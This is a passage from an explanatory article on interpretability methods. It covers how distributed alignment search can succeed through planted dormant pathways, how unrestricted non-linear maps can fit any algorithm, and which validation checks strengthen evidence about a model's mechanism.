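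Results for a single setup can also be unstable. Rerunning one GPT-2 setup on a different graphics card reduced the number of replacements that succeeded through the wrong mechanism from 246 out of 1,024 to 66 out of 853.

### What optimisation finds

DAS often found the planted pathways when Liu and Chen trained it on the altered models. The table gives the share of DAS's successes in which planted pathways supplied more than half of the margin, for the three visible types.

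| Model | Pronouns | Subject-verb agreement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 90–95% | 0.2–7% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 81–91% | 17–26% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 86–97% | 46–47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95–100% | 47–76% |

The search seems to find whichever route is easier. GPT-2 has a strong signal for subject number, so DAS didn't need to use much else. These percentages show that high interchange accuracy can't rule out a shortcut, but they don't estimate how often DAS is wrong in ordinary models, which may have no such convenient shortcuts.

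Liu and Chen tried penalizing unusual downstream activity, but only in GPT-2. On the pronoun task with visible pathways, the penalty cut the share of successes that relied mainly on planted pathways from at least 98.5% to under 5%. DAS still succeeded 87–89% of the time, compared with 94–98% without the penalty. The penalty failed when they barred DAS from the directions that carry most of the genuine signal. DAS then succeeded less often, and at least 92% of its successes still relied mainly on the planted pathways.

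Liu and Chen also applied the downstream test to unmodified models, counting a success as suspect if its score exceeded 1. For standard interventions, at most 0.8% of successes were suspect in GPT-2 and the Pythia models, and none were in Qwen. They then ran restricted searches, which exclude the main directions of variation and the direction that ordinary DAS finds. In Pythia-6.9B, excluding one main direction left 2,232 successes, none of them suspect, which fits the view that the genuine signal extends beyond a few directions. In Qwen, about 30% of the successes on subject-verb agreement were suspect when the search excluded one or four main directions (49 of 154 and 47 of 155, respectively). All of these came from swaps at the last token.

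The Qwen cases are only candidates for wrong-mechanism successes, because self-repair can distort the score and nobody knows their true mechanism. The low rates elsewhere don't rule out such successes. In the models with planted pathways, the same cutoff caught 80% to 94% of wrong-mechanism successes of the visible types, but at most 2.6% of those that kept every neuron in range. The test also covers only MLP neurons at the last token, so it would miss a pathway that ran through attention heads.

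### Maps that can fit any algorithm

DAS uses straight directions, but a researcher could instead use a curved, reversible map to turn the activation into new coordinates, swap some of those, and map the result back. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that with no limit on the map, any network can be matched perfectly to any algorithm that gives the same outputs on ordinary inputs. The main conditions are that different inputs produce different activations and that the later layers can produce every possible output.

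The conditions suggest why. If each input has its own activation, that activation identifies the input, and the map can compute the algorithm's variables from it. After the swap, the reverse map can produce whichever activation makes the later layers give the algorithm's answer, so the map does the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

In experiments by Sutter and colleagues, flexible maps reached 100% interchange accuracy on the task of identifying who receives something, even in language models with random weights. The maps also aligned the task's algorithm with the smallest Pythia models, which can't do the task. Perfect accuracy required less complex maps as training progressed, so accuracy with a simple map may still be informative. But Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow.

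Most researchers already restrict the map to linear functions, which blocks this result. The restriction assumes that the network stores its variables linearly, and there is growing evidence that some are not stored that way. A linear search may therefore miss a variable that the network uses. The restriction also doesn't prevent a replacement from activating a dormant pathway, since Makelov and colleagues' direction is linear.

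Even when one algorithm matches the model well, others may too. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) notes that researchers have proposed by hand only a few of the vast number of candidate algorithms. A high score is more convincing when the same search, with the same kind of map, fails to find a good match for rival algorithms.

### Which checks to run

In their survey of sparse autoencoders, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, rate a targeted intervention with the predicted effect as moderate evidence about a mechanism. Stronger evidence includes tests of alternative pathways. For a swap of subject number, those tests could start with the following:

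- **Swap the whole activation at the same place, using matched sentences.** If one direction changes the verb but the whole activation doesn't, the direction may rely on a dormant pathway. This check can wrongly reject a direction whose effect another part of the activation normally cancels.
- **Search in the residual stream.** Makelov and colleagues recommend this because everything written earlier at that token passes through the stream. It doesn't protect against pathways in later layers. All of Liu and Chen's interventions were in the residual stream, and DAS still found the planted units.
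- **Hold later neurons within their normal ranges.** To learn what this test can detect in a particular model, a researcher can plant a pathway and see whether the test finds it. Unusual combinations of normal values may still escape.
- **Repeat the search on a network with random weights.** If it succeeds there too, the success is not evidence of anything the model learned. A failure doesn't rule out a dormant pathway that exists only in the trained network.
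- **Test new contexts as well as new words and sentence templates.** This can expose some context-dependent errors. A hidden pathway that works on every sentence tested will pass.

When the swap changes sparse autoencoder features, the researcher should also keep the part of the activation that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct (the reconstruction error). The edited activation is then $h + D(z' - z)$, where $h$ is the original activation, $z$ and $z'$ are the feature values before and after the edit, and $D$ is the matrix that converts features back into an activation. Using the autoencoder's reconstruction in place of $h$ would mix the effect of the edit with the effect of dropping that error. Keeping the error does not guarantee that the edited activation lies in the natural region.
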